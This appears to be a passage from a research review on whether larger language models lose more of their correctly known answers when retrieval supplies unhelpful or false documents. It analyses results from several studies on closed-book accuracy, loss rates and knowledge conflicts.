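In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 professional topics and found that accuracy clearly rose with size among models with public weights. The best accuracy was 39% in November 2025, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Small models remain far behind. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports 12.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 14.7% for the 9-billion-parameter version.

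### Which facts larger models add

The gain from size depends heavily on how hard the question is. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty. A tenfold increase in parameters added only 7 points in the easiest tier, where small models already did well. It added 28 to 30 points in the third and fourth tiers, but only 2 in the hardest. Li used the results of six reference models to assign the tiers, so some of this pattern comes from the sorting method.

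Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern without sorting questions that way. The genuine references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models recall more of the less-cited literature, but even the largest have limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

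*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) first documented this unevenness by searching training datasets for documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training data.

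Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, connected the same pattern to retrieval. They built PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, a database entry linking a book to its author becomes a question about who wrote the book. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views.

Models answered far more questions about popular subjects than about obscure ones, and greater size helped mainly with the popular ones. Retrieval greatly improved accuracy on obscure subjects for models of all sizes. Mallen and colleagues then tried retrieving only for less popular subjects, which raised accuracy by up to a further 10%. This gain means that retrieval had, on balance, been lowering accuracy on some popular subjects. Today's models know many facts that the very old models in the study could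 not recall, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still lists rare, specialist, cultural and time-dependent facts as persistent weak points.

So the higher baseline should matter most for moderately well-known facts, and hardly at all for the most famous facts or for obscure, recent or private ones. Suppose a small model answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly from memory and a large one answers 98%. The large model then needs a loss rate only 8% lower to match the small one's NDR. On moderately well-known facts, with accuracies of 20% and 60%, it needs a loss rate two-thirds lower. On obscure facts, with accuracies of 1% and 3%, the ratio is the same, but the large model can lose correct answers on at most 3% of questions. For a company's private files, closed-book accuracy is close to zero at every size, so models have almost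 no correct answers to lose.

### What else moves closed-book accuracy

Size is only a proxy for knowledge. On Li's test, Llama 3.1 70B scored as well as the fitted line predicts for a model roughly four times its size. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like a model with 18 billion, perhaps because it often declined to answer. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. For such models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each word.

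A closed model's price tier is an even weaker guide. GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5, which fits Li's view that the Pro tier mainly adds computation per answer.

Newer models don't necessarily know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time after accounting for size. Between the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the score on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability rose from 18 to 27, but accuracy on AA-Omniscience only went from 12.7% to 12.8%. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B matches a version of GPT-5 on general ability but scores far lower on a measure that combines knowledge with abstaining instead of guessing. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise from 54.5% to 72.1% on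 SimpleQA Verified between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from extra parameters because Google hasn't disclosed the models' sizes.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs, can also change which facts a model holds. Li compared the wrong answers that different models gave to questions about rare facts. Unrelated models almost never gave the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o and several other models on 36% to 50% of the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Li suspects that ERNIE's training data included other models' outputs. If so, distillation passes on errors along with facts. Distillation could help a small model on popular questions, though the flat trend over time suggests that it hasn't increased total knowledge much.

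Contamination also inflates the baseline, because a model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well without knowing much else about the subject. Epoch AI flags Qwen3-Max-Instruct as a suspected case on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their questions to reduce the risk. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so contamination may also exaggerate the difference between model sizes. A retrieval study that uses a contaminated test will start with a closed-book accuracy that is too high, and will probably overstate how many correct answers retrieval puts at risk in ordinary use.

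A model's willingness to guess may distort comparisons even more. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's closed-book accuracy therefore couldn't exceed 18%, so its NDR on those questions would be at least 82%. Model size is a poor predictor of willingness to guess. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently less likely to answer wrongly when they could have declined.

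In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty, and refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. This gives a fairer measure of what models can recall, but it also adds lucky guesses and half-remembered answers to closed-book accuracy. Models can easily lose such answers by chance, so a model that guesses freely will tend to have a higher lost share than an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure.

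## Second premise: how often a known answer is lost, by model size

Larger models have more correct answers to lose, but this lowers their no-degradation rate ($1 - ad$) only if the loss rate $d$ doesn't fall fast enough to compensate.

Few studies measure both closed-book accuracy and the loss rate at several sizes. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Sanchit Pandey did so with 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, and models from 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model first answered without documents. If the answer exactly matched the reference, Pandey counted the question as known to that model. The models then answered again with passages from dense retrieval and, separately, with a passage that contained the answer, as a best case.

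### More answers lost, at a lower rate

Three of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, so they make the cleanest comparison.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known without retrieval ($a$) | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Loss rate, dense retrieval ($d$) | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Lost share, dense retrieval ($ad$) | 5.8% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Loss rate, passage with the answer | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
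| Lost share, passage with the answer | 5.1% | 6.2% | 7.7% |

Pandey doesn't report lost shares. They are simply the known share multiplied by the loss rate.

The argument predicts this pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model has 2.06 times as many known answers as the 1.5-billion one, but its loss rate is lower by a factor of only 1.25, so its lost share is higher. To match the smaller model's lost share with dense retrieval, it would need a loss rate of about 31%. The lost share also rises with size when the prompt contains the answer.

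The loss rates are imprecise because the models knew few answers. With dense retrieval, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 73% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 43% to 59% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These intervals overlap, so the loss rate may not fall with size, which would strengthen the argument. Even at the ends least favourable to the argument (73% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger), the larger model has the higher lost share, 8.0% against 6.6%.

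The lost shares are also approximate because the known shares seem to cover all 1,000 questions, while the loss rates cover only the 756 for which Pandey's document collection had a passage containing the answer. The paper's percentages and its total of 2,588 errors are consistent with 86, 125 and 166 known questions among those 756. With dense retrieval, the models lost 55, 67 and 85 of them. The lost shares are then 7.3%, 8.9% and 11.2% of the 756, higher than in the table but in the same order.

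The smallest model, SmolLM2, has 360 million parameters and shows how little NDR can mean on its own. It knew 11 of the 756 answers, lost all 11 with retrieval and corrected none of its errors. Its NDR was therefore 98.5%, the best of the four models with this breakdown, although it got every question wrong once it had documents. (Eleven questions are far too few to estimate a loss rate.)

Pandey concludes that below 7 billion parameters, the presence of retrieved text causes the losses, whatever its quality. The evidence is that only the 7-billion model kept statistically significantly more known answers with a passage containing the answer than with ordinary retrieval. But the improvement was similar at all three sizes (7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 percentage points). The largest of the three models had about twice as many known questions as the smallest, which alone makes a difference of that size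 easier to detect.

### Are the losses really this large?

Both the loss rate above 50% and the low correction rate are surprising. With the answer in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B corrected only 14.6% of its errors. The same model answered about 80% of questions correctly when Cuconasu and colleagues gave it a relevant passage among weak distractors. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, so something in Pandey's set-up made the models look worse.

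Exact-match scoring is one likely cause. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3-billion model replied with a full sentence saying that construction ran from 1887 to 1889, which counted as wrong because the reference answer was just "1889". A model that gave the bare year from memory and the full sentence with retrieval would count as having lost the answer. Accepting answers like these raised the 7-billion model's correction rate from 14.6% to about 21%, so formatting explains some of the low scores but not most.

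Refusals may matter more for the comparison between sizes. The default prompt was to answer from the provided context, so a model that follows it may decline when the context looks unhelpful. When a passage contained the answer, refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors but only 7% of the 3-billion model's. Pandey also tried a prompt that let the model fall back on its own knowledge, but accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without retrieval. However, the paper gives full results only for the 3-billion model, which seldom refused anyway, so a looser prompt could reduce the 7-billion model's losses more.

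The retrieved passages were also poor. They came from a collection of 500,000, about 2% of English Wikipedia. According to the paper, the top five passages from dense retrieval included the answer for 16.3% of questions, but this average includes a third dataset that Pandey left out of the experiment because no retrieved passage contained an answer. For the questions Pandey used, the figure was about 24.5%. Even the top twenty passages contained the answer for only 38.2% of the Natural Questions items, compared with the 78.4% that Karpukhin and colleagues achieved with all of Wikipedia. A passage counted as containing the answer if it included the right words, so one that mentioned Denmark could count even if it didn't say the Jutland Peninsula is there.

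Pandey also compressed the Qwen and SmolLM2 models to 4 bits per parameter to run them on free hardware, and compression can make a model less accurate. However, retrieval lowered the accuracy of an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B from 24.0% to 17.5% on 200 questions. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of questions on which the model loses a correct answer, so that share was at least 6.5%.

Pandey's own pilot study, which used 200 questions, fits the argument least well. Dense retrieval lowered accuracy by 11.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 7.5 at 3 billion and 2.5 at 7 billion, whereas in the main experiment the net decline grew with size, from 1.6 points to 1.9 and then 2.9. The pilot figures are net changes, not the share of known answers lost, and 2.5 points is only five questions. But a net drop of 11 points means that the 1.5-billion model lost correct answers to at least 11%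 of all questions in the pilot, almost twice the 5.8% in the table. Pandey's main results therefore fit the second premise but are weak evidence for it, and they cover only models that are small by current standards.

### Larger models change fewer answers

For larger models, the most detailed evidence comes from questions about pictures. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from CVQA, which covers many areas of culture, and WorldCuisines, which covers food. Both are multiple-choice tests in dozens of languages. With retrieval, each prompt included five passages from Wikipedia. One question shows a plate of yellow rice and asks what the dish is called. Without retrieval, a model may guess "Biryani", while a passage about Indian lemon rice can lead it to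 the correct answer, "Chitranna".

Anugraha and colleagues measured "correctness retention", the share of correct answers that stay correct with retrieval, which is one minus the loss rate, or $1 - d$. They also measured the "correction rate", which is $g$. They plotted both against the relevance of the passages, which another model rated from 1 to 5.

When the passages' relevance was below 2, models kept only 40% to 60% of their correct answers. With the most relevant passages, they kept 95% to 100% and corrected 80% to 90% of their errors. At a given level of relevance, the largest models tended to keep the highest share of their correct answers and often corrected the lowest share of their errors.

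The paper shows these rates only as plots, so it is hard to tell whether the loss rate fell enough to offset the higher baseline, but the threshold is easy to work out. On CVQA, closed-book accuracy rose from 59.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma3 to 74.3% for the 27-billion version. The larger model therefore needs a loss rate only 20% lower to match the smaller one's NDR, for example 12% instead of 15%. The 72-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL needs a loss rate 23% lower than the 3-billion version's. If the largest models are as clearly better at retaining known answers as Anugraha and colleagues describe, they could easily pass these thresholds and have the higher NDR.

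Some of that advantage may come from guessing. Suppose a model picks one of the four options at random whenever it lacks the answer. The smallest Gemma3 model's score of 59.2% would then consist of about 45.6 percentage points from known answers and 13.6 from lucky guesses, so guesses would make up 23% of its correct answers. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they would make up 12%. Adding any text to the prompt could change the guesses. The small model would then lose a larger share of its correct answers even if it was no more likely than the larger one to follow the passages.

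### A rival account

Anugraha and colleagues propose that larger models have "inertial priors", meaning that new text in the prompt is less likely to change their answers. This would explain why retrieval helps large models less, without appealing to their higher baseline accuracy. This rival account predicts high retention and a low correction rate, so large models would keep most of the answers they already had right but fix few of the ones they had wrong.

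The two accounts make opposite predictions about NDR. A model that changes fewer answers has a lower loss rate, which raises its NDR. Inertia can therefore explain a smaller benefit from retrieval, but it can't explain why Cao and colleagues found a lower NDR in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in an 8-billion one.

Inertia alone can't turn a gain into a loss either. Suppose that it multiplies both the loss rate and the correction rate by the same fraction $s$. The net benefit of retrieval becomes

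$$(1-a)sg - a\,sd = s\,[(1-a)g - ad]$$

A smaller $s$ brings the net benefit closer to zero but never changes its sign. Retrieval can help a small model and harm a large one only if the large model has higher closed-book accuracy or the correction rate falls faster than the loss rate as model size increases.

The accuracy figures in *M4-RAG* include several such reversals. These are the results for the better of its two multimodal retrievers, which search with the picture as well as the question:

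| Model | CVQA, without → with retrieval | WorldCuisines, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 59.2% → 65.0% | 48.3% → 52.7% |
| Gemma3 12B | 69.4% → 70.0% | 62.5% → 59.5% |
| Gemma3 27B | 74.3% → 72.6% | 66.2% → 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.3% → 63.6% | 46.2% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.3% → 67.1% | 53.9% → 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 68.8% → 71.7% | 60.0% → 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 63.7% |

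Anugraha and colleagues write in their abstract that retrieval often makes larger models worse, and their results support this, although they write in one figure caption that adding it "consistently improves" on the baseline for every family and size. With this retriever, the largest model in each of the two families lost accuracy on both tests. The other multimodal retriever lowered accuracy for ten of the eleven models on CVQA and for all eleven on WorldCuisines. Searching with a written description of the picture lowered accuracy for every model on both tests.

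The pattern isn't universal. The Qwen3-VL models, which reason before they answer, gained accuracy on CVQA at every size. On WorldCuisines, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions lost accuracy, while the 30-billion-parameter version stayed about the same.

The larger model's higher baseline accuracy could explain the whole reversal in Gemma3 on CVQA. If retrieval made both models lose 14.5% of their correct answers and correct 35% of their errors, accuracy would rise by 5.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and fall by 1.8 points for the 27-billion-parameter model, as happened in the experiment. These rates were chosen to fit the results, so this doesn't show that the two models' actual rates were the same. But it does show that a larger model can lose accuracy with retrieval even if it is no more likely than a smaller one to lose a correct answer and no less likely to correct an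 error.

A low correction rate in large models also has a simpler explanation. The questions they get wrong tend to be harder, since they already know the answers to the easier ones. A small model also misses many easy questions, which an ordinary Wikipedia passage is more likely to answer.

Anugraha and colleagues' best-case test is a better check on inertia. For WorldCuisines, they gave the models a human-written description of the dish in the picture. After subtracting newly spoiled answers, this removed 17% of the errors made by the smallest Gemma3 model and 36% of those made by the largest. In Qwen2.5-VL, the figure rose from 21% at 3 billion parameters to 42% at 72 billion. The description should have helped large models less if they paid less attention to good evidence, so they seem able to use it. Their low correction rate with ordinary retrieval may have more to do with the passages.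 The subtraction leaves some doubt, because a small model that fixed many errors but spoiled many correct answers would also get a low figure.

The rival account has some support outside picture questions. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and gave them real web documents on both sides. "Plasticity" was the average amount by which the documents moved a model's probability of answering yes, in either direction. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, it followed the curve

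$$\text{plasticity} = 0.180 \, x^{-0.097}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, a model with ten times as many parameters shifts by about 20% less. The fit is loose, since size explained only 47% of the variation, and it rests on 100 questions.

Naphade also describes an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as about ten times more volatile than Llama 3.1 70B, with shifts of 0.075 and 0.0074. That comparison is probably misleading, because the two numbers nearly match the change in each model's average probability of answering yes, and shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out in an average. The documents changed 17.1% of the DeepSeek model's answers and 12.1% of the Llama model's, a much smaller difference. When all the documents opposed the model's original answer, the two models changed it about equally often, 67.6% and 62.9% of the time.

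Other work suggests that large models can be more responsive than small ones to text in the prompt. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), larger models relied more on outdated notes that looked recent. They were also better at reading the dates, and this ability went along with more trust in the notes. A larger model may be better at judging which text deserves attention, which helps when the clues are reliable and hurts when they aren't.

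### Loss rates in commercial models

The loss rates of leading commercial models are much lower than those in Pandey's experiment. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, the source of the 6.7% average loss rate on scientific questions, tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that required one to four facts. Each model could search up to five times, using what it had found to decide what to look for next. The paper gives exact loss rates for four of the models, and multiplying these by closed-book accuracy gives their lost shares:

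| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Loss rate | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2402 | 32.3% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The two Claude models had higher closed-book accuracy than the others and still lost fewer answers, which shows that a high baseline doesn't necessarily mean more lost answers. Closed-book accuracy varies by a factor of 1.6 in this table and the loss rate by a factor of 5, so the loss rate largely determines which models lose the most. These results don't refute the argument about size, because most of the models' sizes are undisclosed and three companies trained them.

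This study may understate the loss rates. Llama 3.3 70B produced an average of 11 tokens per question without retrieval, just enough for a short answer, and 429 with retrieval, including notes on what it had found so far. The extra reasoning may have prevented some errors that the same passages would have caused in a simpler system. A model can also lose fewer answers by searching less. GPT-5 stopped after the one required search, without all the evidence, on 124 of the 390 multi-step questions it could already answer.

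A comparison within one company's product line gives a different result. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026) tested six models for Wysa, which makes a mental health chatbot. The models sorted 1,680 user messages into categories such as panic attack, trauma and no risk. Retrieval gave them similar messages that clinicians had labelled. The study's counts of right and wrong answers are enough to calculate the loss rates.

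Without retrieval, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right about 78% of the time. With retrieval, Flash lost 88 of its correct answers (6.7%) and Pro lost 189 (14.4%). The baselines were practically equal, so a higher baseline can't explain Pro's larger loss. The labelled examples seem to have made Pro more likely to flag risk. The share of harmless messages that it correctly labelled "no risk" fell from 90.1% to 75.2%, while it caught many more panic attacks. Gupta and colleagues measured judgement rather than recall of facts, so their result provides little evidence about lost knowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that the higher tier is always harder to sway.

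The cheapest model in the study, GPT-4.1 nano, fits the usual expectation better. It had the highest loss rate, 15.3%, and retrieval switched 39% of its answers between right and wrong. But its closed-book accuracy was only 48.3%, so it lost correct answers on just 7.4% of messages, compared with 11.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*IRB* (2026) found that when leading models know the answer to a factual question, they usually still give it if the retriever returns the wrong text. The best current models are therefore unlikely to lose known answers at rates near Pandey's 50%.

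### How quickly the loss rate falls

In most comparisons within model families, larger models are harder to distract. Amiraz and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter version was the easiest to distract in each of the three families they tested. But one of these models, Falcon-3-3B, often failed to follow the instruction to abstain, which made it look more distractible than it was.

The improvement may level off at larger sizes. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors lowered accuracy less in the larger ones. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the results at 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical. If loss rates level off in the same way while larger models continue to gain knowledge, the share of all questions on which a known answer is lost will rise with size among the larger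 models, even if it falls among the smaller ones.

In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), larger Cerebras-GPT models were better at resisting distractors in meaningful text but more prone to copying words from meaningless text. Retrieved passages are normally meaningful, so the first result is more relevant to RAG.

Training can have a much larger effect than model size. *Memory vs. Context?* measured how often models gave the answer they had memorised when the prompt contradicted it. Larger Qwen3 base models generally did so more often, but larger Pythia models tended to do so less often on questions about company headquarters. On questions about who wrote a book, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant lowered the rate of memorised answers by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 points in Ministral-3-8B, which is the same size.

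No study measures loss rates on ordinary factual questions across a wide range of model sizes, but a rough estimate is possible. Going by Li's test of factual knowledge, a model with 70 billion parameters will have a lower NDR than one with 8 billion unless its loss rate is at least 28% lower. On Naphade's curve, plasticity falls by 19% between those sizes. If the loss rate falls by the same proportion, the larger model will lose about 12% more answers, so the argument holds.

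That estimate assumes that plasticity on contested questions is a reasonable proxy for the loss rate on factual ones, and that the questions are about as hard as Li's. With a 19% lower loss rate, the larger model would lose fewer answers than the smaller one on easy questions, such as those about capital cities, but more on questions that only the larger model can answer, because the smaller model has no correct answers there to lose.

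## Whether knowing more protects a model from misleading documents

Ordinary retrieval mostly returns unhelpful text. A harder test is a document that states a false answer, perhaps because it is outdated, contains a typo or is forged. Knowing more might protect a model, because a model that has learned the correct answer can detect the error and ignore the document. But misleading documents might instead do more harm to a model that knows more, because it starts with more correct answers that they could change.

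The first prediction is that the loss rate $d$ falls as closed-book accuracy $a$ rises. The second is that the lost share $ad$ rises with $a$, which can happen even if $d$ falls.

### Five models with false reference articles

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) turned the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, into short reference articles. Each article restates one question and gives its answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, one for each combination of four kinds of error and three levels of severity.

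Five models answered the same 700 questions under 15 conditions: without retrieval, with correct articles, with each of the twelve corruptions, and with all the articles mixed together. The retriever returned up to five articles per question, and the prompt didn't warn the models that any might be wrong.

Every model scored at least 98.6% when given correct articles. The most damaging corruption overall was "factual corruption", in which the article names a wrong option as the answer in the same authoritative tone. The table gives average accuracy over the three severity levels.

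| Model | Closed-book accuracy ($a$) | Accuracy with false articles ($A$) | Possible lost share ($ad$) | Minimum loss rate ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 27.2% | 15.1% to 42.3% | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% to 49.6% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 74.7% | 3.9% to 25.3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 29.9% | 53.2% to 70.1% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 52.2% | 34.5% to 47.8% | 40% |

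The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures. Rearranging the formula for net benefit gives

$$ad = (a - A) + (1-a)g \geq a - A$$

The drop in accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the lost share. The lost share can't exceed either $a$ or $1 - A$, since every lost answer is wrong with retrieval. The true values are probably near the lower bounds, because an article that states a wrong answer should rarely correct an error.

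Qwen3-32B went from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 53.2% of all questions. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't have lost that many even if every false article had misled it, because it answered only 42.3% correctly without the articles, including lucky guesses. Llama therefore has the higher no-degradation rate (NDR), consistent with the second prediction, although it had the lowest accuracy of the five models with false articles.

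But closed-book accuracy only sets an upper limit on how much accuracy a model can lose to misleading documents. The actual loss depends on how the model weighs documents against its memory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5 points lower than Qwen3-32B without retrieval but 45 points higher with false articles, so the two models evidently do this weighing very differently.

Opus 4.6's closed-book score looks too low, since it is a newer and higher-tier model than Sonnet 4. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each reply, so it may have picked the wrong letter when a reply began with an explanation. If Opus 4.6's true score were 90%, it would have lost at least 17% of its correct answers, or 15.3% of all answers. That loss rate would still be less than half the minimum for any of the other models.

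As in M4-RAG, some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If Llama picked an option at random whenever it lacked the answer, only about 23 of its 42 points came from knowledge.

The articles are also unusually persuasive, because Haiku wrote them from the test items and each one addresses the exact question. Haiku's style may partly explain the results, particularly for the two Claude models. The five models differ in developer, training and use of reasoning as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

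### Corrupted articles that still contain the answer

In the same experiment, "relevance poisoning" lowered the models' scores by at most 5 points compared with correct articles. Yang, Ma and Du suggest that models can discard off-topic content more easily than fluent misinformation. In the main text, they describe these articles as having uninformative filler in place of their content, but according to the appendix, Haiku only added two or three off-topic sentences and kept the correct answer.

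The scores are consistent with the appendix. Llama answered 94.0% of questions correctly with these articles and 42.3% without retrieval, a gain that would be nearly impossible if the articles lacked the answer. The result therefore shows that a few stray sentences next to the answer do little harm. It is not evidence about passages that lack the answer, which are the usual failure in retrieval. The "numeric typo" articles also keep the correct option's letter, and Llama scored 88.6% with those.

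The "contradiction" articles give the correct answer and then a false one. Opus 4.6 scored 89.2% with them, over 10 points higher than it did from memory, so it made some use of the correct answer. The other four models all scored lower than they did from memory. Sonnet 4 scored 51.0%, about the same as when the article gave only the false answer.

When the retriever could return any article, about 79% of the results were corrupted, though many of those still contained the answer. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Opus 4.6 by 14 to 32 points. It lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy by 4.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by 1.5, though Qwen's drop is within the margin of error. Those two models had the highest closed-book accuracy, as the higher-baseline argument predicts, but with five models this could easily be a coincidence.

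### Knowing an answer and keeping it

The first prediction is about individual questions, so a good test has to separate those a model can answer from those it can't. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused* by editing retrieved passages. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again.

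Knowing the answer protected Qwen2.5-7B from false passages, but only a little. The model followed the false passages in 191 of the 220 cases (87%) where it could produce the original value from memory, and in 97% of the 205 cases where it couldn't.

Small models also did badly in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which planted false names in the passages. Of 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name and 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory. Most of the rest were other errors. The models probably didn't know many of the answers, so the 4.3% understates how often they stuck with the correct answer when they knew it.

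Models are somewhat less likely to follow a misleading document when they are more confident in their own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* by altering the answers in documents for 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of the answer it produced without the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the chance by only 45 points.

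Confidence is also a poor guide to which model knows more. In ClashEval, Llama 3 had the highest average confidence of the three models whose probabilities were available and the lowest closed-book accuracy, 22.8%.

The size of a document's error also affects whether a model repeats it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic. It repeated the document's figure when the original 30 mg was changed to 45 mg, but not when it was changed to 300 mg. Abbas and colleagues found something similar with dates. Qwen2.5-14B kept its own date 8.5% of the time when the false one was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. This is a problem for real document collections, where outdated figures are usually plausible.

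The two strongest models in ClashEval make a cleaner comparison than those in RAGStress because they had almost the same closed-book accuracy, 46.3% for Claude 3 Opus and 46.7% for GPT-4o. When given a false document, Opus kept 58.5% of its correct answers and GPT-4o kept 32.7%. The difference in baseline accuracy explains none of that gap.

Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% by using its own probabilities to choose between its answers with and without the document. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers of the same kind, with or without a document, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. But GPT-4o also kept a wrong answer despite a correct document more often, 8.5% of the time instead of 2.1%.

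A more recent model did no better when the false text was plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks requiring its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. By the same reasoning, the model lost at least 62% of its correct answers.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Early work suggested that larger models trust their memory more. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced answers in passages with other names, so that a passage might have the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They tested Google's T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, after training them on Natural Questions. Their measure was the memorisation ratio,

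$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from below 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest.

However, the researchers selected questions that a model could answer with the original passage, but may not have been able to answer from memory. A small model that never learned the answer "Germany" can only repeat "Taiwan". The ratio can therefore rise with size just because larger models have learned more facts.

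Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, found that larger models answered from memory more often over all questions, but were more likely to switch to the false answer in the passage on questions that each model could answer without it.

A large model can have a higher memorisation ratio than a small one and still lose a larger share of what it knew. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and keeps 8 of them when passages contradict those answers, while a large model knows 60 and keeps 18. If both follow the passage on every other question, the memorisation ratio is 8% for the small model and 18% for the large one. But the small model lost 60% of the answers it knew, and the large one lost 70%.

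Newer studies have compared more sizes within a family. Abbas and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models and found that the share of cases in which the model kept its original value rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. This looks like growing resistance, as in M4-RAG, where larger models changed fewer answers. However, like the memorisation ratio, this share includes questions whose answers the smaller models didn't know.

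Even at face value, the improvement is small. The smaller model followed the false passage in 98.8% of cases and the larger one in 86.7%, a factor of 1.14. If those were the shares of correct closed-book answers that each model lost, the larger model would lose more answers in total once its closed-book accuracy was more than 14% higher in relative terms, for example 23% instead of 20%. Models of those sizes normally differ in knowledge by much more than that.

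Counting some answers differently could change this conclusion. In 140 cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false value but also gave the one it had learned in training and added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passage. The 7-billion-parameter model gave one such answer, and the smaller models gave none.

Such an answer at least gives the reader a warning. If these cases count as resistance, the share that followed the passage falls to 53% for the largest model. That model would then lose more answers than the smallest one only if its closed-book accuracy were at least about 85% higher. A scoring program that looks only for the false value may therefore overstate how easily larger models are misled.

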